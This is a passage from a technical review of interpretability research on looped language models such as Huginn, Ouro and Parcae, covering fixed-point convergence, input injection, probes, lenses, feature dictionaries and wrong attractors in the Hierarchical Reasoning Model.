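To test for fixed points, Blayney and colleagues ran the models for 128 passes on 256 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They measured how far each layer's state on each pass was from its state on pass 128. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae. Ouro kept drifting, even though its change per pass also shrank to a low level. A small change per pass is therefore weak evidence of a fixed point, since steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero but eventually cover any distance.

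Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, used a looser test on eight models. They counted a token as settled if the last changes to its state were less than a quarter the size of the first ones. In the three models with input injection, 98–100% of tokens settled. They ran Ouro for six passes, and 10–19% of tokens settled in the 1.4-billion-parameter version, compared with 93–96% in the 2.6-billion-parameter version. Six passes are too few to rule out a slow drift in the larger model, but the difference suggests that results from one Ouro model may not apply to the other.

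Geiping and colleagues found that some tokens in Huginn have a state that circles in an orbit instead of settling at a fixed point, such as the "3" in a problem about a 3 egg omelette. The state of other tokens slides steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starts. Blayney and colleagues later classified every token in the GSM8K test questions and found such behaviour in only 0.02% of them. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used, the figure rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. The exact numbers depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. Although these tokens are rare, a researcher can't assume that a particular token has a fixed point.

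How far the state seems to move also depends on where one measures. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model with three separate loops: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank rapidly over 5 to 10 passes. Between loops, the state moved much farther than it did in an average step of the preceding loop. They describe this as fine refinement within blocks and coarser drift across them. The cosine between successive steps levelled off at around 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees, so each step still went partly in the direction of the last, although they describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal.

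The steps from pass to pass can be small even when the state moves a lot within each pass. In the two-layer example, the number at the end of each pass stops changing while each layer still moves it by 3. Pappone and colleagues looped only one or two layers at a time, so their loops had few layers in which such a cycle could occur. They acknowledge other limits of their study, which used a single small model, averaged over tokens, and observed the states without testing what the steps do.

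### Why input injection steadies the state

Blayney and colleagues separated the effects of architecture from those of training by testing 12-layer models with random weights. No arrangement of the normalisation steps (which rescale vectors to a standard size) was stable without input injection. Adding it let most arrangements reach fixed points, but Ouro's remained unstable. Ouro's drift may therefore have two causes, its lack of input injection and its arrangement of normalisation steps, so adding input injection might not be enough to stop it.

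Part of the explanation comes from an equation that Prairie and colleagues use to separate the linear part of an update from everything else:

$$z(t+1) = A\,z(t) + B\,e + N(z(t), e).$$

The matrix $A$ determines how much of the old state carries over directly, $B$ feeds in the input, and $N$ contains the attention and other nonlinear steps. Without $N$, the state would settle only if the spectral radius of $A$ were below 1. In a block without injection, each layer adds its result to the old state, so $A$ is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is 1. Models such as the retrofitted Llama instead pass the state and the input together through a learned matrix. Blayney and colleagues prove that, in very wide models, the usual random starting values for this matrix put the spectral radius of $A$ below 1.

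Training can undo this. In Prairie and colleagues' experiments, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more. Parcae prevents this by making $A$ diagonal and keeping its diagonal entries between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while an unconstrained model without extra normalisation did so only at the lowest.

After training, the spectral radius of $A$ was 0.48 in retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in retrofitted OLMo-2. Blayney and colleagues also report 0.24 for Huginn but warn that the equation does not hold there, because Huginn normalises the state itself. The equation does not hold for Ouro either.

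The full Jacobian also includes the slope of $N$, so these numbers are not its spectral radius even where the equation holds. If the state is a single number, for example, $A = 0.5$ and a slope of 0.8 in $N$ add up to 1.3, which is unstable, while $A = 1$ and a slope of −0.5 add up to 0.5, which is stable. The measured distance to pass 128 is better evidence that these models settle.

### Each pass repeats the stages of a whole model

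Research on feedforward transformers has found that some layers mainly mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for many tasks (a stage called embedding), and late layers refine the next-token prediction. A looped model could spread these stages across all its passes or repeat them on each pass.

For the first stage, Blayney and colleagues use a mixing score. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, in a text of $n$ tokens. Then

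$$\text{mixing score} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{-\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}}{\log i}.$$

The numerator is the entropy of the token's attention, and $\log i$ is its maximum. A token contributes 0 if all its attention is on one token and 1 if its attention is spread evenly across all available tokens. If the fourth token divides its attention equally between two of the four available tokens, it contributes $\log 2 / \log 4 = 0.5$.

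In retrofitted Llama, the score rose and fell across the layers of the block and then went through nearly the same pattern on the next pass. Each layer soon approached a constant score of its own. Blayney and colleagues compared these profiles with those of feedforward models, using an ordinary Llama for the first three models below and a Parcae trained with a single pass for the fourth. The correlations, averaged over passes, were:

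- 0.89 for retrofitted Llama
- 0.47 for Ouro (0.64 on its first pass)
- −0.24 for Huginn
- 0.81 for Parcae.

The two highest figures, for Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, should be discounted somewhat. Retrofitted Llama started with Llama's weights, so some similarity is unsurprising. Both profiles also include opening and closing layers that run only once, which make up 8 of the 14 layers compared in Retrofitted Llama and 12 of 18 in Parcae. Ouro learned its weights from scratch and has no such layers, so its moderate correlation is a cleaner test of whether a loop develops these stages by itself. Small models that Blayney and colleagues trained with four passes, and with a loss only on the final output, also developed a repeating cycle, so Ouro's stages are less likely to be merely a result of scoring every pass.

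Training history can directly shape the cycle, as it does in the larger Ouro model. Its developers duplicated the smaller model's 24 layers to get 48, then trained the model further. Each half of the block still follows Llama's profile, so a single pass goes through the stages twice.

Huginn is the exception, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its normalisation. In many transformers, a few entries of the state grow extremely large, and earlier work linked these "massive activations" to the mixing stages. Huginn rescales the state repeatedly inside every layer, which prevents them from forming. When Blayney and colleagues switched off the component that produces massive activations in retrofitted Llama, the model's profile stopped resembling the feedforward model's. This supports their explanation, though removing the component may also have disrupted other things.

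Huginn lacks a familiar mixing cycle, but it still changes from pass to pass. Probes trained to pick the right answer to school science questions became much more accurate over about the first ten passes, then levelled off.

### Ouro converts its state back

In Ouro, the last layers of each pass prepare the state for the output layer, and the first layer then receives that same state as input for the next pass. When Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens inside the later passes, accuracy began high, fell in the early layers and rose again towards the end. They conclude that the early layers convert the state out of the format used to predict words, and the late layers convert it back. Ouro has the neurons that promote or suppress particular words in its repeated block, whereas models with closing layers have most of them in those layers, which run only once.

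Scoring every pass may encourage this, but reusing the same layers seems to encourage it even without such scoring. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) compared the prediction at each layer with the final one in small models that run eight layers twice. In one looped model, the prediction was close to final for about 65% of tokens by the end of the first pass, compared with about 30% at the same depth in a similar model without a loop. Their explanation is that the same layers end both passes, so training them to produce the final output also prepares the state at the end of the first pass for output.

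For interpretability, a layer's position in the block therefore matters more than its position in the whole run. In Ouro, a state from the end of pass 2 resembles the final state more than a state from the middle of pass 4 does.

### Similar stages can hide different circuits

The mixing score can't identify a circuit, because it averages over heads, tokens and prompts and doesn't measure where attention goes. A head scores 0 whether it always attends to the previous token, the first token or the answer. Two heads could swap roles between passes without changing the average.

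Olszowiec and colleagues found some evidence that attention heads keep their roles across passes. This held in all eight models, apart from a drift that the heads shared. But the information a head picks up can change. In one test, they used prompts that state the answer to a question and measured how much attention the last token gave that answer in the final layer of the block. On the first pass, the answer got no more attention in any model than it would if attention were spread evenly. In Ouro-1.4B, this attention then grew sixteenfold within two passes, to about twice the even level. Huginn reached a similar level more gradually. Parcae stayed at the even level, although its mixing profile matched its feedforward control far better than Ouro's matched Llama's.

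The same layer may use different weights on each pass. Lee and colleagues also trained looped mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has a router that selects some of several small networks ("experts") for each token. Their model selected two of eight experts. In seven of its eight layers, 25–53% of tokens got two entirely different experts on the second pass, and only 4–14% got the same two. If the router had chosen at random, those figures would have been about 54% and 4%, so in some layers the second choice was almost unrelated to the first. A circuit found on the first pass of such a model could be missing from the second because its weights are not in use.

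This problem also exists outside looped models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examines ordinary language models of about a billion parameters and distinguishes heads that show a characteristic attention pattern from heads that cause success at a task. Mixing scores are coarser than head-by-head patterns. The repeated stages are a good reason to look for familiar circuits in looped models and suggest which layers to search first, but showing that the circuits are there would require intervening on individual components, separately for each pass.

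### Running past the trained number of passes

If a model has settled, its stages should stay the same however long it runs. Blayney and colleagues found this in retrofitted Llama, but Ouro's stages drifted away from their trained pattern at later passes. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B for six passes instead of its usual four, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt also fell, from a peak of 0.605 to 0.580.

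These two models differ in many ways, so Blayney and colleagues designed a more controlled comparison. They took the 140-million-parameter version of Parcae and replaced the matrix $A$ with a single number $\rho$, which then equals the spectral radius. They trained versions with $\rho$ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, using an average of 8 passes and a maximum of 16, then ran them for up to 128 passes. At $\rho = 1.0$, the state kept growing, perplexity rose outside the trained range of passes, and the mixing stages drifted. At $\rho = 0.25$, the state's size and the perplexity stayed steady, and the stages remained close to those at pass 16.

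This is the best evidence that stability keeps the stages in place, but $\rho$ also affects memory, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. When $\rho$ is 0.25, less than half a percent of the old state carries over directly after four passes, compared with all of it when $\rho$ is 1.0. Stability also doesn't make extra passes useful. In Prairie and colleagues' tests of Parcae, improvement levelled off near the average number of passes used in training.

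A growing state is not always harmful, either. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) took the released Ouro models and removed the step that rescales the state between passes, but kept the rescaling before the final output. On a task of evaluating logical circuits, where guessing gives 0.5, the intact Ouro-2.6B scored 0.642 at four passes and 0.583 at 32. The altered model scored zero from four passes on, although its state had barely grown, reaching at most about twice the size it had after one pass. Its output was at first spread over almost the whole vocabulary, and by 32 passes it mostly gave one token that was not a possible answer.

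That result makes the rescaling look essential. Yet when Viakhirev and colleagues trained 19-million-parameter models from scratch, 16 with the step and 16 without, those without it did better. Both kinds trained with four passes:

| Passes | Accuracy with rescaling | Accuracy without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.713 | 0.948 |
| 4 | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.618 | 0.981 |
| 32 | 0.584 | 0.932 |

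The state grew almost fivefold in the models without rescaling. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that this growth may itself help, because each pass then changes the state by a smaller proportion, but they did not measure the size of the changes. Blayney and colleagues had seen a similar "illusion of convergence" in random models without input injection, where the direction of the state appeared to converge only because its length kept growing. But the output layer in Viakhirev and colleagues' models rescales the state before using it, so the output depends only on the state's direction, and a steady direction may be enough. It is still unclear why growth went with worse predictions in the Parcae experiment and better ones here. The two experiments used different tasks and architectures.

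The released Ouro models needed the loop they ran to match the loop they were trained with. Viakhirev and colleagues traced part of this dependence in the small models by removing the rescaling after training and then retraining selected parts. Retraining the output layer recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on the circuit task, and retraining the last layer of the block as well recovered all of it. If changing something inside a loop makes accuracy collapse, the change may therefore have disrupted how the model reads out its state rather than a component that works out the answer.

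## Reading the steps along the way with probes, lenses and feature dictionaries

A looped language model can repeat the same stages of processing on every pass and still get further with a problem each time. If a question needs five steps of reasoning, the state might hold the first result after one pass and the second after two. Reading those results would then be a substitute for reading a written chain of thought. Researchers have found such sequences in small models trained on artificial tasks, but little sign of one in Huginn. This difference may come partly from the tools used to look for them.

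### Steps that belong to the solver

In a deep equilibrium model, the solver shapes the intermediate states, so they can hide a chain of steps that the update map contains. Take a state with three entries and an update map that sets the first to the input $x$, the second to the first plus 1, and the third to twice the second. With $x = 3$ and a start at $(0, 0, 0)$, plain iteration gives

$$(3, 1, 0) \;\to\; (3, 4, 2) \;\to\; (3, 4, 8)$$

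and then stops changing. The intermediate result, 4, appears one pass before the answer, 8.

Solvers take other routes to the same fixed point. Newton's method, which Broyden's method approximates, jumps from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(3, 4, 8)$ in one step, because this map is linear apart from its constants. Anderson acceleration, another common solver, blends the outputs of recent passes, using the weights that minimize the blended residual. If it blends two passes, its second state is about $(3,\, 2.24,\, 0.82)$. The 2.24 is a mixture of 4 and 1 that no step of the calculation produces.

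All three runs use the same weights and reach the same fixed point, but only plain iteration gives a clear chain of steps. Researchers can rerun an equilibrium model with plain iteration, if that converges, but the steps they then study aren't the ones the solver takes. The looped models in the experiments below don't have this problem because they apply their blocks directly.

### Following a walk around a ring

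Ordinary text has no agreed correct values for a model's intermediate states, so in *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a task that has them. The prompt lists the arrows of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, then asks which node is a given number of hops from a start node. If the arrows lead from 3 to 11, then to 6, 2 and 9, the answer for four hops from node 3 is 9. Training covered 1 to 15 hops and scored only the final layer's predictions, so the models were not directly trained to work out the nodes along the way.

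The main comparison was between a four-layer block that runs eight times and an "untied" network of 32 layers, each with its own weights. Both apply 32 layers, but the looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the untied one 25.7 million. Sesodia and colleagues trained each model five times at three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). They counted a run as solving the task if it reached 80% accuracy at every number of hops:

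| Learning rate | Looped (4 layers × 8 passes) | Untied (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

An untied network can therefore represent a solution, but training finds it over a narrower range of learning rates. Additional supervision helped, with two of five untied runs succeeding at the highest learning rate when Sesodia and colleagues also scored predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24. The looped model's advantage was less consistent on a ring of 32 nodes. One looped run mastered six hops, another mastered one and the third mastered none, while all three untied runs mastered one.

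Besides sharing weights, the looped model started training with some of its weights at zero and received a learned vector that marks the pass number. That vector makes its update map change slightly from pass to pass. Three of four models trained without the vector still solved the task, so the loop doesn't depend on it.

### The staircase

To see where each node appears, Sesodia and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every layer and every hop. Each probe had to name the node from the vector just before the answer. They fitted the probes on 4,000 new prompts, tested them on another 1,000, and measured

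$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy of the probe} - \text{accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels}.$$

The subtraction removes whatever a probe can achieve without real information about the node. They called a hop decodable once its selectivity reached 0.5. For questions with four hops, these are the first layers at which that happened in one successful run of each kind:

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
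|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, learning rate 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Untied, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied with supervision at layers 8, 16 and 24, learning rate 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped model, about one more hop becomes decodable with each pass. In the untied model, nothing past the start node is decodable for 25 layers, and then everything becomes decodable within five. The third model, which was trained with extra supervision, also progresses gradually, though in less even steps, so gradual progress is not unique to looped models. The looped model progressed gradually without the extra supervision.

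The staircase also depends on the number of passes. Sesodia and colleagues compared three looped designs on eight-hop questions, each with 32 layers in total:

- With 16 passes of two layers, two of three runs advanced about one hop per pass and had the answer by pass 12. No further hop appeared in the remaining passes.
- With eight passes of four layers, the models needed about two passes for the first hop and later made two hops in a single pass.
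- With four passes of eight layers, they made several hops within a pass and reached the answer in the last one.

Each model learned its own pace during training, which is different from one model adjusting its pace when given more or fewer passes. The designs also look more alike when compared by layers instead of passes. The design that made eight hops in 12 passes of two layers used three layers per hop, and the other two used at most four. The results may therefore reflect how many layers a hop needs as much as what a pass is for.

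Sesodia and colleagues checked whether the models took a shortcut. On a ring of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward lead to the same node as four hops back. In a model with 16 passes, all 12 forward nodes were decodable with a selectivity above 0.9, while selectivity for the nodes on the backward route peaked at 0.29.

The model from the third run with 16 passes answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, although a linear probe could never decode the nodes at hops 2 to 7. The model may have represented those nodes in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may have used a different method.

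### Do later passes use the intermediate results?

A probe can pick up information that the rest of the computation doesn't use. To test for this, Sesodia and colleagues replaced a run's states just before the answer and at its first digit with states from a "donor" prompt, which had the same ring but a different start node. They then let the remaining passes finish. On six-hop questions, two of five models gave the donor's answer every time if the swap came after pass 2 or later. A third did so 97% of the time after pass 2 and almost always after later passes, while a fourth did so only from pass 6 onward. The fifth was unreliable even without a swap.

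The swapped states clearly determine the answer, but they may contain more than the current node. A harder test took states from a donor with a different ring and the same start. If a state only records "now at node 6", the model should continue from node 6 along its own prompt's arrows. Only one of five models did this more often than chance, in at most 19% of cases compared with about 6% by chance. The states are therefore meaningful within their own prompt, but mostly don't hold a node number that works in another prompt.

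Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, ran a cleaner test. Each prompt defines a small machine with a table that lists the next state and an output for each state and input symbol. A list of 32 symbols follows, and the looped transformer has to report the machine's state and output after the last one. The transformer's two-layer block runs 32 times, receiving the input on every pass but no signal of the pass number. The results for the $k$-th symbol became readable at pass $k$.

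Zhou and colleagues paired symbol lists that differed only in their first eight symbols and copied the vector for the eighth symbol, at pass 8, from one run to the other. The swap should have changed some later result in 237 of the 256 pairs. In all 237, and in each of ten models, every later state and output matched the run that supplied the vector, when read at the pass that first computes it. The copied vector has no access to later symbols, so it can't already contain the later results, and the model must have computed them from it.

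By pass 32, the models had lost so many earlier results that no test example had all 32 correct at once. Someone who looked only at the final pass would have concluded that the models never worked out the intermediate steps.

An answer can also be readable from a vector before later computation can rely on that vector. Zhou and colleagues froze each symbol's vector as soon as its answer first appeared. In models trained to retain their answers, accuracy at the last symbol fell from 100% to about 4%. Freezing the vectors two passes later restored accuracy to 99.8%, though models trained in another way needed four passes. The answers were correct from the start, so the extra passes must add something else that later positions need. Zhou and colleagues suggest this could be information about timing or order.

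### Huginn under the lens

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer without writing out its working. Huginn got only 19% right with 16 passes.

They decoded the state after every layer with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs Huginn's two closing layers before the output layer. The lenses gave opposite results for the four layers in the repeated block. With the logit lens, the first three layers often decoded to numbers and the fourth to words such as "unity" and "friendships". With the coda lens, the first two layers decoded to general words such as "answer" and "clarification", while nearly every top word from the fourth layer was a number.

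Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output feeds both the next pass and the closing layers. Plotting lens readings layer by layer produces large swings that repeat on every pass and could be mistaken for the model revising its answer. They therefore compared readings from a single layer across passes, using the layer that worked best with each lens.

Lu and colleagues chose 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, if Huginn reasoned step by step, 6 should become prominent before 7. Instead, both results rose quickly during the first few passes, and the final one usually ranked higher. Around pass 6 the two swapped places in most examples, which might mean that the model reconsiders the answer, but the researchers did not test this. Without written reasoning,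 accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, and it was no higher with 256. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9%.

### Why one model shows a chain and another doesn't

The tasks are an obvious difference. Every ring question has one correct node per hop, and training covered every number of hops. Most words in ordinary text don't require such a sequence of steps. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the likeliest next word after each pass and found that 76–89% of answer tokens were already final after the first pass in Ouro, Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo-2. In Huginn, this was true of only 33%, and it took 8 to 11 passes to reach 90%. Even a late decision isn't evidence of a chain of steps, since one answer may overtake another as the state settles. Lu and colleagues' questions also need only two operations, which a block of four layers might carry out within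 a pass or two.

Sesodia and colleagues also trained each model with a fixed number of passes, so it could learn to spread the hops over them. Huginn was trained with a new number of passes at every training step, and its weights were adjusted using only the last eight. Learning to do each hop at a particular pass is less useful when the number of passes is unpredictable.

Sesodia and colleagues point out that the readout accounts for some of the gap. When they applied the logit lens to their own models, it showed the current node in only one run for each number of passes. In the other runs it showed only the final answer, even where probes could decode the intermediate hops. Lu and colleagues used lenses but no probes, so they could have missed a similar chain in Huginn.

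Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a lens that does not assume a shared format. They measured how small changes in an early state $h$ affect a later target state $h_{\text{target}}$, and averaged the result over 1,000 Wikipedia prompts:

$$\bar{J} = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{target}}}{\partial h}.$$

Multiplying $h$ by $\bar{J}$ translates it into the target's format, and the output layer then turns it into words. The lens produced only punctuation for the first three of Ouro's four passes when the target was the model's final state, but it produced meaningful words when the target was the state at the end of each pass.

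Those lenses showed something closer to a chain in Ouro-2.6B. For a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the middle layers of the first pass gave only words such as "boots" and "footwear". On the second, third and fourth passes they gave "Italy", which is not in the prompt. For an easier question about the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was the top word after one pass. These are single examples, but they suggest that Ouro needs more passes for harder questions.

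In Huginn, the lens worked only for states within about two passes of its target. When asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the model had "Tokyo" as its top word by pass 2 or 3, and the word stayed readable through all 16 passes. That did not mean the state was storing the word. When Wang and Reid cut off the repeated input from pass 8, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass. When they swapped in another prompt's input, even as late as pass 12, the output switched to that prompt's answer in all 30 tests.

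Huginn therefore keeps recomputing its answer from the input, and a result from pass 3 would not last until pass 10 unless later passes recreated it. That makes a long chain across passes less likely, but doesn't rule one out, because Zhou and colleagues' models also had input injection. Huginn is also weak at two-step questions, so there are few chains to find in it.

Even a good probe may become less informative later in a run. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) reports that additional passes narrow the gap between what a looped model's representations contain and what it outputs, but partly because the representations lose knowledge.

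### The same patterns without a loop

The ring experiments compared looped models with untied and untrained ones. Studies of hidden reasoning often lack such controls. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) show why these controls matter by examining Coconut and CODI, two methods that replace written reasoning with "latent thoughts". The model feeds its last layer's output vector back in as the next input token. Each thought gets a new position in the sequence and earlier ones stay in place, so these models do not settle.

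Earlier work had reported that Coconut explores several paths through a graph at once, because its thoughts spread probability over several possible next nodes and then shifted it toward those that led to the target. Aswal and colleagues trained a control in the same way, but with fixed learned tokens in place of the fed-back thoughts. The control showed the same pattern and solved 95% of the graph problems, compared with 98% for Coconut. Removing the thoughts from either model barely changed its accuracy. Neither feedback nor a search in the thoughts is therefore needed to explain the pattern.

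Removing the thoughts did lower accuracy in arithmetic, from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI. Yet when Aswal and colleagues decoded the thoughts with a logit lens, they found correct intermediate results more often in the control than in CODI. Decoding intermediate results from a model therefore doesn't show that its special architecture produced them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, are more optimistic about the same two methods. They also found that the thoughts were almost never necessary for logic puzzles, so they concentrated on arithmetic. They listed the ten most likely words for each thought, then searched backwards from the answer for numbers that could produce it. If the solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, the search looks for 30 and 40 before 70. Depending on the model, they recovered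 a complete known solution for 65–93% of correct answers.

Some of these matches could be luck, because the search looks for known solutions, and a typical problem had five acceptable ones. But complete solutions were harder to find when the model answered incorrectly, which suggests that many matches are genuine. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that needs no known solution. It proposes a step, changes the prompt and checks whether the decoded words change as they should if the step is correct. The method found a verified chain for most correct answers and for a minority of incorrect ones.

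These results are encouraging for hidden reasoning in general, but they may not carry over to looped models. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, and Coconut's training replaces the written steps one by one with thoughts. Huginn had no such training, so we have less reason to expect its passes to correspond to steps a person would write.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is closer to a settling network, and here too the directions that best reveal a fact to a probe are not especially important to the model. It has a low-level state that changes often and a high-level state that changes more slowly. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained probes that detected broken Sudoku rules and other facts with about 90% accuracy by the end of a run. Removing the directions that the probes used had about the same effect as removing random directions.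 The model did depend on the high-level state as a whole, since clearing it at every step lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3%.

### Feature dictionaries in a loop

Probes detect only what a researcher thinks to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of features, each a direction in the state. Rodrigues and Kang trained such dictionaries on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Removing features changed the model's behaviour more than removing probe directions did, but removing the 50 top-ranked features had no more effect than removing 50 random ones. They conclude that the computation is spread widely across the state, but their ranking may have missed the important features, or the dictionary may have divided the state up badly.

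Rodrigues and Kang also describe work by Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), who removed sparse features from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model to study how local effects spread across a puzzle. There seem to be no published experiments with sparse autoencoders trained on Huginn or Ouro, so much of what follows is reasoning about what such experiments would have to handle.

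The nearest substitute is Wang and Reid's "concept inventory", which rewrites each state as a sparse sum of lens directions, one for each word in the vocabulary. They asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro answered correctly. The number of layers and positions where "Italy" was among its active words rose from 177 to 390 over the four passes, while "euro" peaked on the second pass and then declined. Huginn wrongly answered "euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared among its active words. This method can find only concepts that have a word in the vocabulary, whereas a sparse autoencoder might find others.

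The inventory also produced a false trend. Concepts seemed to accumulate during the run when lenses were aimed at only four of Huginn's 16 passes, but with a lens for every pass, the count was nearly level for most of the run. The apparent growth arose because some states were further than others from the lenses' targets. A dictionary fitted to one pass and used on others could create similar trends, because its errors would grow as the states became less like its training data.

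Researchers could instead train a separate dictionary for each pass. Each dictionary would fit its pass better, but features would be hard to follow from one pass to the next. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained dictionaries on models that carry a state from token to token, which is a different kind of recurrence from settling. When two dictionaries differed only in their random seed, fewer than 1% of individual features in one had a close match in the other. If a feature from pass 3 has no counterpart at pass 4, the model's representation may have changed, or the second dictionary may have split up the same information differently.

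A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one set of features that reads from and writes to several layers at once. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a crosscoder on an ordinary 18-layer model reconstructed activations better than separate dictionaries with the same total number of features. In an iterative model, a crosscoder could treat each pass as a layer and learn a different direction for each feature on each pass.

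A single dictionary per layer may be enough for Huginn. Wang and Reid fitted separate lenses for targets at passes 8 and 12, and the matrices for states at the same distance from the target were almost identical (a cosine of 0.9991). A given direction therefore has nearly the same average effect soon afterwards, whichever pass it occurs on. In Ouro the average cosine was 0.885, so separate dictionaries might be useful. Either way, the training data would need to be chosen carefully, because if a model settles by pass 10 of 32 and all passes are sampled equally, more than two thirds of the data would be near-copies of settled states.

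A direction can change its meaning even if its effect stays the same. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, probes could still decode a node for about two passes after the walk had moved past it. By then, in the run where the lens worked, the output layer gave that node almost no probability. A feature that is active whenever "node 6" is decodable would mean that the walk is at node 6 on one pass and that it has already left on the next. To tell these meanings apart, a researcher would have to compare the feature's activity with the correct node on each pass, as well as look at the examples that activate it most.

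At a fixed point, a feature is part of both the input and the output of the same pass, so its meaning depends on what sustains it. In the one-number network $z \mapsto \tanh(2z + x)$ with $x = 0$, the state can settle near +1 or near −1, and a positive value means only that the run started on the positive side. At $x = 0.6$, every run settles near +1, so the positive value is due to the input. A dictionary would give the two positive states the same feature at almost the same strength. Changing the input and the starting state separately would show which one the feature depends on.

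The loop also magnifies a dictionary's mistakes. Suppose a researcher replaces the state with its reconstruction on every pass, to check that the features contain what the model needs, and that each replacement adds the same small error $e$. Near a stable fixed point, the total displacement approaches

$$(I - J)^{-1} e.$$

Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9, an error of 1% per pass builds up to 10%. So a dictionary that reconstructs single states well could still move the network to a different answer, especially if the fixed point is near the edge of its basin.

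## Networks with several stable answers, some of them wrong

When an input has several attractors, a researcher explaining the network's answer has to include the run's starting state and which basin it was in. If there is only one attractor, the researcher can leave the starting state out.

A wrong answer can also have different causes, which call for different remedies. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, distinguish four situations:

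- No attractor gives the correct answer, so neither extra passes nor new starting states help.
- Correct and wrong attractors exist side by side. New starting states help, because some may lie in the correct basin.
- The correct attractor has a small or weakly attracting basin. New starting states may find it, and extra passes help runs that approach it slowly.
- The correct attractor has a large basin. Most runs reach it, and extra passes bring them closer.

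The most detailed study of wrong attractors is *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026). It examines the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. The model solves 55% of the test puzzles after training on altered copies of 1,000 other puzzles.

### A training shortcut that assumes a fixed point

The model runs for up to 16 passes, and training scores its output after each one. Tracing every score back through all earlier passes would be expensive, so training works out only how the weights affected the latest pass and treats the incoming state as given. The model's designers justified this with the fixed-point equation. If the state has settled at $z^* = f(z^*, x; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, then

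$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

The shortcut drops the factor $(I - J)^{-1}$, which accounts for the earlier passes, so it is accurate only if $J$ is small. If the state is a single number and $J = 0.5$, the exact gradient is twice the shortcut's value. If $J = 0.9$, it is ten times as large.

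The argument also depends on the state no longer changing once the puzzle is solved. On Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, the output did not change again after it became correct. Ren and Liu then blanked out a single row or a single cell in complete grids. On these very easy puzzles, the model was stable only about 75% of the time. In other runs it filled in the grid correctly and then introduced errors, and occasionally it never solved a puzzle with just one cell to fill. The model has no mechanism that copies the given digits to the output, so it can overwrite those too.

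They attribute this to the training data. The model saw only very hard puzzles, and the shortcut trains each pass separately, so the model got little practice at finishing a nearly complete grid. To test this, they added a copy of each training puzzle with some of its blanks filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

This does not show that the shortcut was invalid on the training puzzles, because filling in more digits changes the input $x$ and therefore the update map. An unstable answer to an easy puzzle is weak evidence about stability on a hard one. Maze-Hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes, provides more direct evidence, since its test mazes resembled those used in training and the same late instability still appeared in most failures.

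### Plateaus and rival attractors

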